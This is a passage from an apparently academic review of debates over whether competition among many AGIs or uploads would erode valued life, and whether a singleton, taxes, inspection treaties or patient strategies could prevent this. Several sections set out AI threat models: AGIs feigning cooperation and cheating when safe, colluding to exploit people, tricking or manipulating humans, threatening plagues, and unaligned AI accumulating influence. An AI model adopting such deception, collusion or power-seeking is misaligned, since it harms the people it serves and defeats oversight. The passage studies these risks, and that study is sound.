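That is 3% after 100 years but 0.3% after 1,000. A population that grows at a constant rate *g* will have less and less per head once *t* exceeds 3/*g*. That point comes after 300 years for a population growing 1% a year, and after a little over four months for one that doubles every month.

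*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) makes the same point against the hope that advanced technology will give everyone whatever they want. Even if our descendants could use 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light, that energy would still be finite. Those who stayed near the crowded center would notice the limits most.

### Art and play as costly signals

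The disequilibrium does not explain why people dance and tell jokes, since our ancestors did both long before birth control. Biologists explain many such displays as costly signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health. A poem or a lavish party may similarly be a sign of intelligence or wealth. If future minds also need to prove their qualities to one another, art and humor might survive competition because their benefits would outweigh the resources they use.

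Bostrom could not rule this out, but he gave three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, easier ways to prove the same qualities may become available. A bank deciding on a loan relies more on account statements than on the applicant's watch, and future minds could hire auditors to inspect them directly and certify what they find. Third, a signal can require sacrifice without having any value in itself. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed great quantities of their own wealth at ceremonies, and young men join gang fights to look tough. Selection might preserve signals like these and eliminate ones that people value, such as music.

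In *The Future of Sex*, Hanson agreed that our descendants will not make children by mixing two parents' features at random, but he disputed what follows from this. He expected them still to form long alliances with partners whose abilities and loyalty they cannot be sure of, and to adapt flirting, testing and jealousy to that purpose. His argument also bears on auditing. Traits such as loyalty may be spread throughout a complex mind, so that an inspector could judge them more easily from what the mind does than by looking in any one place. If so, auditors could certify a bank balance much more easily than such traits. Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, suggest that intelligent organisms are likely to face similar social challenges wherever they evolve, which gives Hanson's view some support. But they are discussing organisms that evolved,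 and engineers could give uploads other ways to meet those challenges.

Hanson replied more generally in *Play Will Persist* that play does much more than advertise. Birds, turtles, fish and even some invertebrates play, although nearly all animals live close to subsistence, and human foragers and farmers played too. Young animals spend an estimated 2 to 15% of their daily calories on play. It can also be dangerous. In one set of observations, southern sea lions killed 26 seal pups, 22 of which had been playing just before the attack. Hanson reasoned that a behavior so widespread despite its energy use and danger must bring large benefits, such as practice, discovery, trust and a settled ranking within the group, and that uploads would need these as well.

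This is good evidence that competition at subsistence does not automatically eliminate play. It is weaker evidence about uploads, because much animal play is practice for the young, whereas a copied upload starts work as a trained adult. Animals also stop playing for long periods when they are starving or under severe stress. Hanson limited his confidence to the early part of an age of uploads and offered little assurance about the indefinite future. Bostrom agreed with him about why play exists. *Existential Risks* says that play presumably evolved because it was useful, but warns that nothing guarantees that what is useful later will be something we value.

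### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Eudaemonic agents could lose in two ways. They might lose their resources to others until they died out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth kept falling. In the earlier example, the AGIs that grew at 8% a year lost share to those that grew at 10%, for as long as total wealth could grow.

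The outcome depends largely on property rights. If eudaemonic agents can keep what they own, they need not die out. Bostrom doubted that they could keep it in the long run, because more productive rivals might seize their property openly or gain enough influence over governments to change the law. Even perfect enforcement would protect only existing property, and faster competitors would reach most of the unclaimed resources in space first, as in Hanson's race between the stars.

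Bostrom came to judge the milder outcome more harshly. In *Existential Risks*, he wrote that a merely relative loss "may or may not" count as a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. In 2004 he wrote that it would still be a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would use up resources that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes.

But the slower group of AGIs grew richer even as its share shrank. Whether such a group has lost anything depends on what would have happened without its rivals. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with half of a total of 1 unit of resources and end with 1% of 1,000 units, which is 10 units. Competition has left them 990 units worse off if they would eventually have reached all 1,000 by themselves, but better off if they would never have got beyond 5.

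Bostrom allowed for the second possibility. He wrote that agents with no inner life could benefit eudaemonic agents if they added enough to total resources. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might do so, much as other species are useful to people today. He aimed to maximize the total resources of eudaemonic agents, or at least keep that total from falling to zero, and did not consider their share important in itself. His 2004 conclusion therefore needs the extra assumption that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have claimed most of what their rivals took. That is plausible for resources in space, which would still be there for slower settlers if nobody else took them, but less plausible for wealth that would not exist without the rivals' work.

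### How likely Bostrom thought the outcome was

Bostrom wrote that we have no strong reason for or against assuming that future conditions will favor either scenario, and he recommended agnosticism rather than confidence that all will turn out well. The earlier *Existential Risks* went a little further, listing the erosion of values by evolution as one of two whimpers that "appear to have significant probability".

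This caution makes the essay hard to refute, and McCluskey found little in it to disagree with, but it also limits the essay's support for a case against a world of many AGIs. A coherent scenario in which evolution goes wrong is enough to undermine the Panglossian view. Showing that many AGIs would be dangerous also requires evidence that joyless or unconscious systems would be more productive, which Bostrom presented only as a possibility, and a reason to think the competition would start and continue. Schwitzgebel guesses that a world without such competition would be unstable, because a single lineage that multiplies exponentially is enough to start it.

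Bostrom nevertheless wanted people to consider the problem early. He thought the loss might take a very long time, but that near-term choices could put the world on a course toward it that nobody could later reverse. He argued that if competition would lead to this loss by default, only a singleton could prevent it.

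## Global control or many powers: the dispute from 2004 to 2013

Bostrom saw only two ways to prevent such a loss. People could keep growth-maximizing agents from arising, or they could change conditions so that eudaemonic agents compete successfully. He argued that the first would fail and that the second would require a single power to control the whole world. If he was right, a balance of power among many AGIs would be an obstacle to the second.

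He also rejected the idea that the winners of such a competition deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good.

### Keeping growth-maximizing agents from arising

Bostrom thought random copying errors were the easy part of the problem, because uploads could check each copy against the original before running it. Other writers later offered reliable copying as a separate reply. But new kinds of agent can arise without copying errors. Uploads that share modules may combine them in ways that have unpredicted results. An upload that adds a mental ability, matures or meets new ideas may come to want different things. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban experimentation, enhancement and social change, and Bostrom considered such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

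Even a perfect barrier to new variants would come too late, because Bostrom assumed that some people alive today would already copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it increased their fitness. Their copies would eventually dominate, and he saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. When Bostrom announced his essay on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, a reader named Sebastian Hagen replied that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be one of the first things he did after uploading. Michael Wilson, another list member, quoted the remark in a reply on 1 October 2004.

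Bostrom kept prevention only as a supplement, for example in laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Laws and institutions already help determine who prospers, and therefore which types are fit. Bostrom proposed adjusting them deliberately, by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing eudaemonic minds at a rate that would let those minds continue to thrive. He preferred this to a ban on outsourcing, which he considered crude because society would lose the work that outsourcing does best.

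The rate could be low if eudaemonic agents own little. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that growth-maximizers gain 10% a year and eudaemonic agents 8%, and that the growth-maximizers own 90% of all wealth. Transferring 2% of the growth-maximizers' gains to the eudaemonic agents would lower the growth-maximizers' growth by 0.2 points, to 9.8%. It would raise the eudaemonic agents' growth by 1.8 points, also to 9.8%, because they own one ninth as much wealth. Both groups would then keep their shares. If each group owned half, the transfer would have to be 10% of the growth-maximizers' gains, and both would grow by 9%.

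People who value eudaemonic life could also pay for it themselves, and governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more. Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market might still fail to preserve eudaemonic life.

The first was imperfect property rights, which made him doubt that eudaemonic agents could keep what they own. Theft could go in both directions, but he expected the growth-maximizers to gain more than they lost because they would be more productive.

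The second was drifting values. Eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their preferences, or pass them on undiluted to their successors. Otherwise, as many agents would have to adopt eudaemonic values as abandoned them. If 1% of the remaining eudaemonic lineages abandoned these values in each generation and none returned, fewer than 1% of the original lineages would still be eudaemonic after 500 generations. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts", in which an agent authorizes others it trusts to reverse any change to its mind that it would not have approved beforehand.

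His third reason was that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a million people would each give $100 to be sure that eudaemonic life survives, and that a fund of $10 million would secure it. All of them would gain if each paid $10. But if the chance of survival rises in proportion to the fund, one person's $10 improves it by only one in a million, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to the giver. Everyone therefore spends the money on something else. This argument applies to people who want eudaemonic life to exist in the far future, since those who want it for themselves have an ordinary reason to pay.

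### Why one country could not do it alone

A state or an AGI could run such a policy within its own territory, but unless the policy happened to maximize the territory's total output, that state or AGI would grow more slowly than rivals without one. Selection would then act on the powers instead of on the individuals inside them. Powers that protected eudaemonic life would shrink, disappear or drop the policy. If they foresaw this, they might drop it before losing anything.

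This step is the strongest part of Bostrom's case against relying on many AGIs, but it does not establish how fast the protective powers would lose. That depends on the cost of the policy and on how much growth remains. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth. One has no such policy and grows by 10% a year until resources run out, by which time its wealth has doubled 80 times, to about a trillion trillion times its starting level. The other uses the transfers described above to keep its eudaemonic agents' share steady.

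| Eudaemonic agents' share of the protective power's wealth | Its yearly growth | Its final wealth compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.98% | 90% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 35% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.5% |

Eudaemonic agents do best in the middle case, where their final wealth is 3.5% of the rival's, compared with 0.9% in the first case and about 0.25% in the last. A moderate policy can therefore survive a long period of growth, but a generous one may defeat its own purpose.

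Once growth stops, a power's survival depends on how easily it can defend its holdings. If defense is easy, a power with a third of its rival's wealth can hold out indefinitely, like the settlers in Hanson's model whose oases take more resources to conquer than they are worth. A power with even a small disadvantage may lose everything if attack is easy. Bostrom's claim that protective powers lose in the long run therefore holds only if growth never stops or nobody can defend their holdings.

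### Alliances that bind themselves

Bostrom raised a difficulty for his own argument in a section called "Detour", where he doubted that the less efficient agents in a war over resources would die out the way less efficient species usually do. Advanced agents can form alliances, and eudaemonic agents would not all be on the same side. Advanced agents might also be able to commit themselves permanently by letting others scan their minds and fix their motives.

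Rival coalitions would then bid for the support of uncommitted agents. Some eudaemonic agents could make a good bargain with the winning coalition, and nobody could break that bargain after the victory. They would be safe forever even though they were less productive than their allies. Eudaemonic agents on the losing side would have no such guarantee.

Bostrom answered that this coalition would itself be a singleton. It would have no outside competitors, and to remain stable it would have to regulate growth among its members. The agents would have fought a war to reach an arrangement they could have set up directly. His answer relies on a broad definition of the term. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), he required only that the highest power be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.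 A world republic or a dictatorship would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and that people hardly noticed.

Some of his examples have no central ruler. All advanced cultures might converge on the same values, or a moral code requiring its followers to favor one another might spread. Once enough agents followed the code and could detect violations, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. In an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, Pablo, Leo and MichaelA (2021) accordingly say that humanity need only behave "roughly like a coherent agent".

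On this definition, the claim that "only a singleton can control evolution" comes close to saying that only an arrangement able to control evolution everywhere can control it. The claim still rules out a loose balance of power in which each AGI sets its own policy, but it allows a world of many AGIs with an enforceable agreement about growth. Supporters of many AGIs could therefore accept Bostrom's argument and use it to work out what such an agreement would need to do.

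Such an agreement would also have to last across interstellar distances. Bostrom suggested giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that it give its successors the same desire. Methods of checking would improve over time, so that the chance of defection in each generation approached zero. The chance must also fall quickly enough. If the chance in a single line of descent is 1% in the first generation and halves each time, the total chance of a defection stays below 2% forever. But if it falls more slowly, to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, the sum has no limit and a defection is certain eventually. When the number of colonies doubles every generation, even halving the chance is too slow. Bostrom also suggested postponing wide settlement until the methods were good enough, which fits Hanson's warning that control has to come before colonists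 disperse.

### The SL4 exchange

Members of SL4 were already arguing about the premises before Bostrom posted his essay. In January 2004, Perry Metzger wrote that selection is as hard to escape as gravity wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that selection also requires frequent death, to free up resources. Metzger pointed out that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. He also expected plenty of deaths "when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones".

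Metzger was right about a growing economy, where shares can shift without deaths. Yudkowsky's condition matters once every resource has an owner. If the owners never die and nobody can rob them, an agent that copies itself only divides its holdings among more copies.

In October, Hagen considered whether a civilization that favored eudaemonic agents would lose out to an alien rival. He argued that two civilizations would probably reach superintelligence at very different times, so the older one's head start might make any loss of efficiency irrelevant. Wilson agreed that alien rivals were not the problem and said the danger came from competition within a single civilization. He added that a "Sysop", a singleton AI that prevents minds from attacking one another, would leave other forms of competition in place unless it also separated conscious minds from unconscious ones.

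Hagen complained that Bostrom's policies would make minds like the one he hoped to become much worse at solving problems. Wilson answered that inefficiency only makes things take longer, and that there is no hurry once competition is under control. He took Hagen's enthusiasm as a reason to want Bostrom's singleton. The alternative was Yudkowsky's "collective volition", a plan for an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Under that plan, Wilson wanted to stop anyone from becoming the kind of mind Hagen described unless everyone affected understood and approved of the consequences. Hagen had also asked what right people had to call a society worthless when they could not understand it. Wilson replied that futures compete with one another, so people have to choose which to aim for.

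Not everyone wanted to restrain competition. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, took natural selection "at every scale" as a fact about the world. He argued that a thinking being's strongest need was a consistent system of rewards directed at survival. Koene, who worked on brain emulation, recommended it as a way for minds to adapt to this environment.

### Copies that act as one

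Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, thought that selection among uploads might produce the means of stopping that selection. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), he defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. His abstract for a seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010), extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

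Superorganisms would have a large economic advantage. They could save a worker's mind when it was performing best, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterward. An upload that cared about its own survival would object to this. A superorganism could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. If wages were near subsistence, even a modest gain in productivity would let it outbid other uploads for hardware, and those that lived on their wages could no longer afford to run.

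The same methods would also address the value drift that worried Bostrom. Each copy would start from a saved mind whose loyalties had passed exhaustive tests, and a fresh copy would replace it before its values had time to change.

Shulman agreed with Bostrom about local powers. A country that banned these practices could fall behind within weeks if its rivals' economies doubled that fast. He also gave a reason to doubt that a defense that needed few resources would save it. Suppose two powers could each destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own members to retaliation. Self-interested individuals would refuse to strike, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and rebuild its members from saved copies. To deter a superorganism, a rival would have to threaten something it cared about, such as its control of territory or every stored copy.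 A third power might also deter it, since an aggressor that had just lost most of its members and hardware would be easy to attack.

But dependable copies could also make treaties enforceable. Shulman described two states that distrust each other and want to restrict dangerous technology:

1. Each state contributes copies of a mind it trusts to a joint inspection team.
2. The team runs inside open-source software that protects the copies from tampering, and all members see the same data.
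3. Each member can independently warn the world about a violation. Other messages are short and public, to prevent hidden codes.
4. The copies regularly return to their saved state, so they do not carry away the secrets of the country they inspect.

With enough such teams, many superorganisms could combine into a singleton without any of them conquering the others. They would only need to agree on the rules and how to enforce them. Shulman thought they would probably attempt this to escape Malthusian competition. But he warned that competition might have made their values quite inhuman by the time they succeeded, so he recommended selecting and testing the earliest uploads carefully.

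Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Values are more unified within a single brain than across a family or a species, and within a firm than across a nation. He saw no reason to expect that uploads, even if they formed somewhat larger organizations, would form one the size of a civilization. Copies that adapt to different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learn back into one mind, so constantly resetting them would slow innovation. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the same gains more easily. For example, an upload could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay to continue it.

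This is a good argument against the idea that a superorganism would take over the world by being more efficient. It is weaker against joint inspection, which requires loyalty only from a limited number of copies doing a narrow job. Hanson's contracts also do not protect values that take resources to maintain. Uploads could use the contracts to coordinate peacefully, but those who could not pay would still be deleted.

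### What the 2013 survey made of many AGIs

Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed these proposals in their survey, which they circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2015. Some of the writers they covered wanted to rely on existing institutions. Hanson thought people should worry less about what AGIs want than about whether they obey the law and respect property. If AGIs did both, humanity could live on its savings like a retired person. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected more efficient robots to displace humans if governments did nothing, but thought taxes could support people for a long time.

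Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that AGIs could ruin people without breaking property law, by tricking them into a series of bad trades. Any such legal system would need strong enforcement, which people could not provide once AGIs had become much more powerful than them. AGIs with the right values would have to do the enforcing, so someone would first have to work out how to build them.

They were equally doubtful about Hall's hope that competition would preserve the traits that make an AGI treat people well. They argued that a better strategy than honest cooperation is to appear cooperative and cheat whenever it is safe. AGIs of similar strength might also cooperate with one another to exploit people. They cited psychological studies in which people who felt powerful ignored social norms more and showed less compassion.

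Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that one nation's refusal to cooperate with regulation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An AGI project is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons program, and the rewards for building AGI first would be enormous. The economist James Miller had suggested that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war. Sotala and Yampolskiy still supported regulation, because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. However, the regulatory plans they reviewed, such as review boards and an international treaty, mainly controlled research, while Bostrom's taxes would apply after AGIs exist, when the question is how fast each kind multiplies.

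They put most of their long-term hopes in designing AGIs that learn human values. This leaves the objection from selection partly unanswered, as they recognize in one case. AGIs closely modeled on the human brain might hold good values but be hard to upgrade, and could lose out to designs that are easier to modify. They therefore insist in the survey that making some AGIs safe is not enough, and that something must also ensure that nearly all AGIs are safe or prevent the unsafe ones from doing serious harm.

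### The risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom granted that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. States can turn bad too, but other states limit the damage. A state that ruins its economy falls behind its competitors, its people may leave, and its neighbors may invade or serve as an example for reformers. Bostrom noted that a bad singleton would face none of these checks, and that surveillance and mind control might let it suppress every internal challenge. Shulman's inspectors would add to the danger, since a government could assign a loyal copy to watch each resident.

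Competition corrects failing states, but it also penalizes states for protecting values that make them less competitive. A singleton would end both effects, so the case for one depends on which matters more. Bostrom thought a singleton of some kind would probably form eventually, but he did not estimate how likely it was to be tyrannical or how likely competition was to destroy what people value. He also treated whether a singleton could solve the problem as a separate question from what anyone should promote now. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger of a single mistake.

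Goertzel, who had proposed the community of AGIs with Pitt, also considered a temporary form of global control. His "AGI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would use surveillance and a large force of robots to prevent dangerous technologies, including more advanced AGIs. After a fixed period, it would hand over control to a more intelligent successor. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw promise in the idea but pointed out that the Nanny would need precisely specified goals, which might be no easier to write than those of an unrestricted AGI. If the goals were wrong, nobody would have the power to remove it.

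## The reply that patient agents can match ruthless ones, 2007 to 2019

Global control would be unnecessary if agents with good values could compete as well as anyone else. Yudkowsky, Shulman and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave different reasons to think they could. If agents are copied exactly, the copies may differ too little for selection to have much effect. An agent that cares about the distant future can also put all its resources into growth now and use them to pursue its values later.

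### Copying and the strength of selection

Metzger had written on SL4 that selection is as hard to escape as gravity. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, objected that this leaves out how strong the selection is. He measured it with Price's equation, which in its simplest form reads

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic).

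Relative fitness is a type's growth divided by the population's average growth. The covariance measures how much growth and the characteristic vary together, so it is small if either varies little.

In the earlier example of two equal groups of AGIs, one group spends nothing on its values and grows 10% a year, while the other spends a fifth of its gains and grows 8%. On average they spend 10% of their gains. The covariance is about −0.0009, so this average falls by about 0.09 percentage points in the first year. If the groups spent 9.9% and 10.1% instead, the gaps in spending and growth would each be a hundred times smaller, and the average would fall ten thousand times more slowly.

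Yudkowsky argued that companies hardly evolve, because new companies do not resemble the ones they came from. Much of a company's character comes from its executives, who cannot be copied into the firms it spins off. If the resemblance is gone after about four generations, selection can accumulate over only that many. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3% advantage has time to spread over 768 generations, and later genes can build on it. Bankruptcy removes bad companies, but that is only one round of selection.

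Self-copying machines built atom by atom could pass on their design exactly for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky expected their designers to remove variation between copies. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting the building instructions so that changing any single bit would scramble all of them. A device with damaged instructions would then fail instead of making slightly different copies.

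Some faults might still spread without any change to the instructions, for example if a defective robot arm built other arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky imagined a fault that happened to help, letting a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, an advantage of one part in a hundred million per generation. After about 266 doublings, one device would have become more devices than there are atoms in the visible universe, but the faulty line would have gained less than two parts in a million on the others.

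One reader replied that Yudkowsky's conditions apply to the evolution of complex structures, but a single step of selection can do harm. If a mutation disables the circuit that tells a device to stop copying, its offspring multiply without limit. Another reader pointed out that encryption is a handicap, because a protected device has to keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt to new threats. Competition might therefore favor unencrypted designs.

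The objection to many AGIs requires only simple selection, in which existing types change their shares of the population. Yudkowsky's argument undermines premise 1 (that agents vary) if all the replicators start out alike, and it undermines premise 2 (that successors inherit the difference) for organizations such as companies. It does not answer the objection if some AGIs are ruthless from the beginning.

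### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman took up that case in 2012 by imagining two neighboring civilizations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. In Hanson's race between the stars, colonists who stopped to pursue their own goals fell behind. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn their resources to creating welfare.

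Their one handicap would be the instructions to do so, which every probe would have to carry. Shulman estimated the effect in three steps.

1. A probe needs an AI to guide it, maps of the sky and the technical knowledge to build more probes. All this might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).
2. Instructions to create welfare later might add one part in a billion to the data. They could simply tell the probe to obey orders that arrive from behind the frontier.
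3. Engines, factories and shielding could weigh far more than the data storage, so the extra data might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, a distance that light covers in less than four days. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in meteorite damage would matter far more. Colonists in the earlier example who paused for one year in every 200-year jump would fall about 50 million light years behind over the same distance.

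Shulman's figures are rough guesses, but the argument can hold even if they are far off. A handicap a million times greater would leave the Eudaimonians 10,000 light years behind, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

The expansion of the universe limits how long selection can act on the colonists. Distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light years. Without that limit, even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind after a race of a trillion trillion light years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before then.

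Shulman also thought the instructions could stay intact during the journey, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors. For example, if a probe carries three copies, each with an independent one in 100 million chance of an error at a given place, the chance that two or more are wrong at that place is about three in ten quadrillion.

Expanding at full speed might still be very wasteful. Hanson had warned that colonists would burn most of what they found to travel slightly faster. Shulman gave the example of taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier. Where such measures made a noticeable difference, the Eudaimonians would use them too, because reaching more galaxies would eventually let them create more welfare. But as space filled up, each sacrifice would win fewer new colonies. The Eudaimonians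 could cut back well before the end, and would have no reason to burn the last oases they settled.

If the two civilizations started with equal shares of the frontier, they would therefore finish with roughly equal shares of the reachable universe. Shulman remarked that an even split without waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. On his argument, premise 1 is false while the race lasts, because both sides put everything into growth. He relied on premise 3, that resources are finite, because that limit ends the race.

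### Self-control, mutants and defense

Hanson agreed that the strategy could work for agents who control a large part of the initial frontier and compete as aggressively as everyone else. They would have to leave each oasis alone until it was too far behind the front to affect the race, which he said requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Hanson's condition about the initial frontier is harder to meet. Agents who copy their rivals' strategy can at best expect to keep their initial share, so Eudaimonians who launched 1% of the first probes would end up with about 1% of the galaxies.

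Another reader named further assumptions, including that no mutant could arise within the Eudaimonian wave that abandoned the goal of happiness and did much better as a result. Such a mutant is less likely on Shulman's numbers, because a probe gains almost nothing by dropping the instructions. But a mutant could gain more by continuing to arm and expand after the others had stopped.

The reader also doubted that settled oases would be easy to defend. If neighbors kept investing in weapons, the Eudaimonians might have to devote nearly all their resources to defense, even after the race was over. The reply was that stars are very far apart, and that threatened settlers could quickly use up their resources on computation, leaving little to steal. This would sacrifice some welfare, because computation takes less energy at low temperatures, and settlers who could safely wait trillions of years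 for the universe to cool could support more life with the same resources.

Sponsors would also have to pay for a payload that brought them no personal benefit. The answer in the discussion was that launching the first probes requires a huge collective effort, and that few people would back a plan to create Locusts. Probes that eventually create something valuable could attract more support. They might also send back scientific information or form a buffer against alien settlers.

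### Selection for patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, extended the argument beyond space. If one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself, both need resources first, so both have reason to acquire and defend them. Selection therefore has no basis for favoring the second person. Christiano concluded that "what natural selection selects for is patience".

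He gave three examples. Patient investors save more and eventually own more. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Citizens who care about government in 100 years will use their political influence for that instead of for today's disputes. The same reasoning applies to the worked example about AGIs, where the group that spent a fifth of its gains fell to a 1% share after 250 years. If it had reinvested everything until then, it would still own half of the total and could begin to spend.

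Christiano gave two reasons why history looks so different. Animals rarely plan backward from distant goals, so selection favors those whose immediate drives happen to lead to expansion. Humans also cannot choose their children's values. Even a charitable foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, and its values gradually return to those of the people available for hire. He expected machines to remove both obstacles. If successors inherit values faithfully, as premise 2 requires, a generous agent can pass on its values as reliably as a ruthless one.

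Patience does not preserve every value, and Christiano expected people's preferences about their own near future to lose nearly all influence. This did not trouble him, because he thought most people's wishes for the distant future were fairly altruistic. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. His evidence came mostly from academics and intellectuals, who he admitted might not be typical.

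Bostrom's eudaemonic agents would also have to go without jokes, games and friendships until the competition ended. Until then their lives would resemble "All-Work-And-No-Fun", except that they would intend to stop living that way. The strategy works better for people who want happy lives to exist someday than for people who want a happy life now.

A commenter questioned whether anyone would build machines with stable values and long-range plans before further selection had changed human values. Many AGI researchers preferred designs that combined rules of thumb, and an agent that kept its values stable might be too inefficient to compete with those designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle the problem between 50% and 90%.

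### Patient egoists and patient fanatics

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepted that strategic altruists might survive but expected them to remain a minority. An investor with a longer time horizon can outgrow one who spends early, but Tomasik found it less clear how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace companies, states and rich individuals who plan shrewdly for the short term. These groups can also invest in AGI and try to influence its values. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to plan far ahead.

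Tomasik also thought that competition could remove much of today's altruism even if strategic altruists survived, because much of today's altruism comes from emotions that are a byproduct of human evolution and serve no long-term plan. He distrusted theoretical arguments for dramatic change and assumed, as a starting point, that the future balance between egoists and altruists might resemble that among today's elites, many of whom he considered mildly altruistic but mostly self-serving.

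Fanatics can be patient too. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tested Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, a standard model of how groups' shares of a population change:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*f* − *f̄*).

Here *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is the rate at which the group spreads and *f̄* is the population's average rate. Crawford began with a group that cares about the distant future and has values like Christiano's. It makes up 1% of the population and spreads at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. Its share reaches 10% within five units of time and 60% within ten.

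Crawford then added fanatics who make up only 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The first group's share now peaks at just over 20%, and after 20 units of time it is back to about 1%. Crawford chose these rates as an illustration. He thought it implausible that fanatics would always spread faster than altruists, but equally implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every group of fanatics. In the model, even if selection favors patience, the outcome still depends on which patient group spreads fastest.

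### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a world where unaligned AI, whose goals people do not share, controls 1% of all resources and humans control the rest. He asked whether humans could expect to have 99% of the influence over the distant future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, humans with similar resources have an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The humans' influence must be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it.

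The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark is never a disadvantage, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. The first player doesn't need to watch a rival and copy its moves. Christiano likewise expected an aligned AI to find its strategy by the methods an unaligned AI would use.

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* explains why similar strategies should lead to similar results. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares always add up to one, so one player can gain only if others lose. Suppose humans hold 99% of the resources and an AI holds the other 1%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each using the AI's strategy. If the rules treat everyone alike, the AI and each human group can expect 1% of the total, so the humans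 together can expect 99%.

Taylor showed that minorities have no such guarantee. Suppose every player chooses one of 100 actions, and those who made the most popular choice divide the prize. A coalition with a majority of the players can agree on an action that outsiders cannot predict, which will always be the most popular. Each outsider has a one in 100 chance of guessing it, so together they can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they make up nearly half of the players. Agents with good values are therefore much safer if they start as a majority.

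Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered the failure of alignment the most important. If every very capable AI ends up with goals that people do not share, people cannot gain influence by building one.

Some goals may also be easier to pursue than others. Large institutions might work best when they aim at simple measures of success, and simple ideologies might persuade people more easily than subtle ones. AIs whose goals are easy to write down could agree on an explicit compromise and join forces, while humans who did not yet know what they wanted might struggle to form equally efficient coalitions. Christiano thought humans could mostly solve this last problem by agreeing to divide their gains or hold a lottery for them.

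Real conflicts can also destroy value, which cannot happen in a unit-sum game. A group with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it received half. The holders of the other 99% could not use the same threat, because they would lose what they wanted to protect. Reckless agents could take risks that others would refuse. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden added that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods such as preventing extinction, so they can leave large groups to contribute most of what is needed.

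People want more than influence. They need to stay alive, and an AI that does not depend on living things could threaten them with a plague. They also want to talk to one another, which gives manipulators a way to change what people want. Most people also use much of what they have for the present. If the AI put all its resources into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence would rise from 1% to about 9%.

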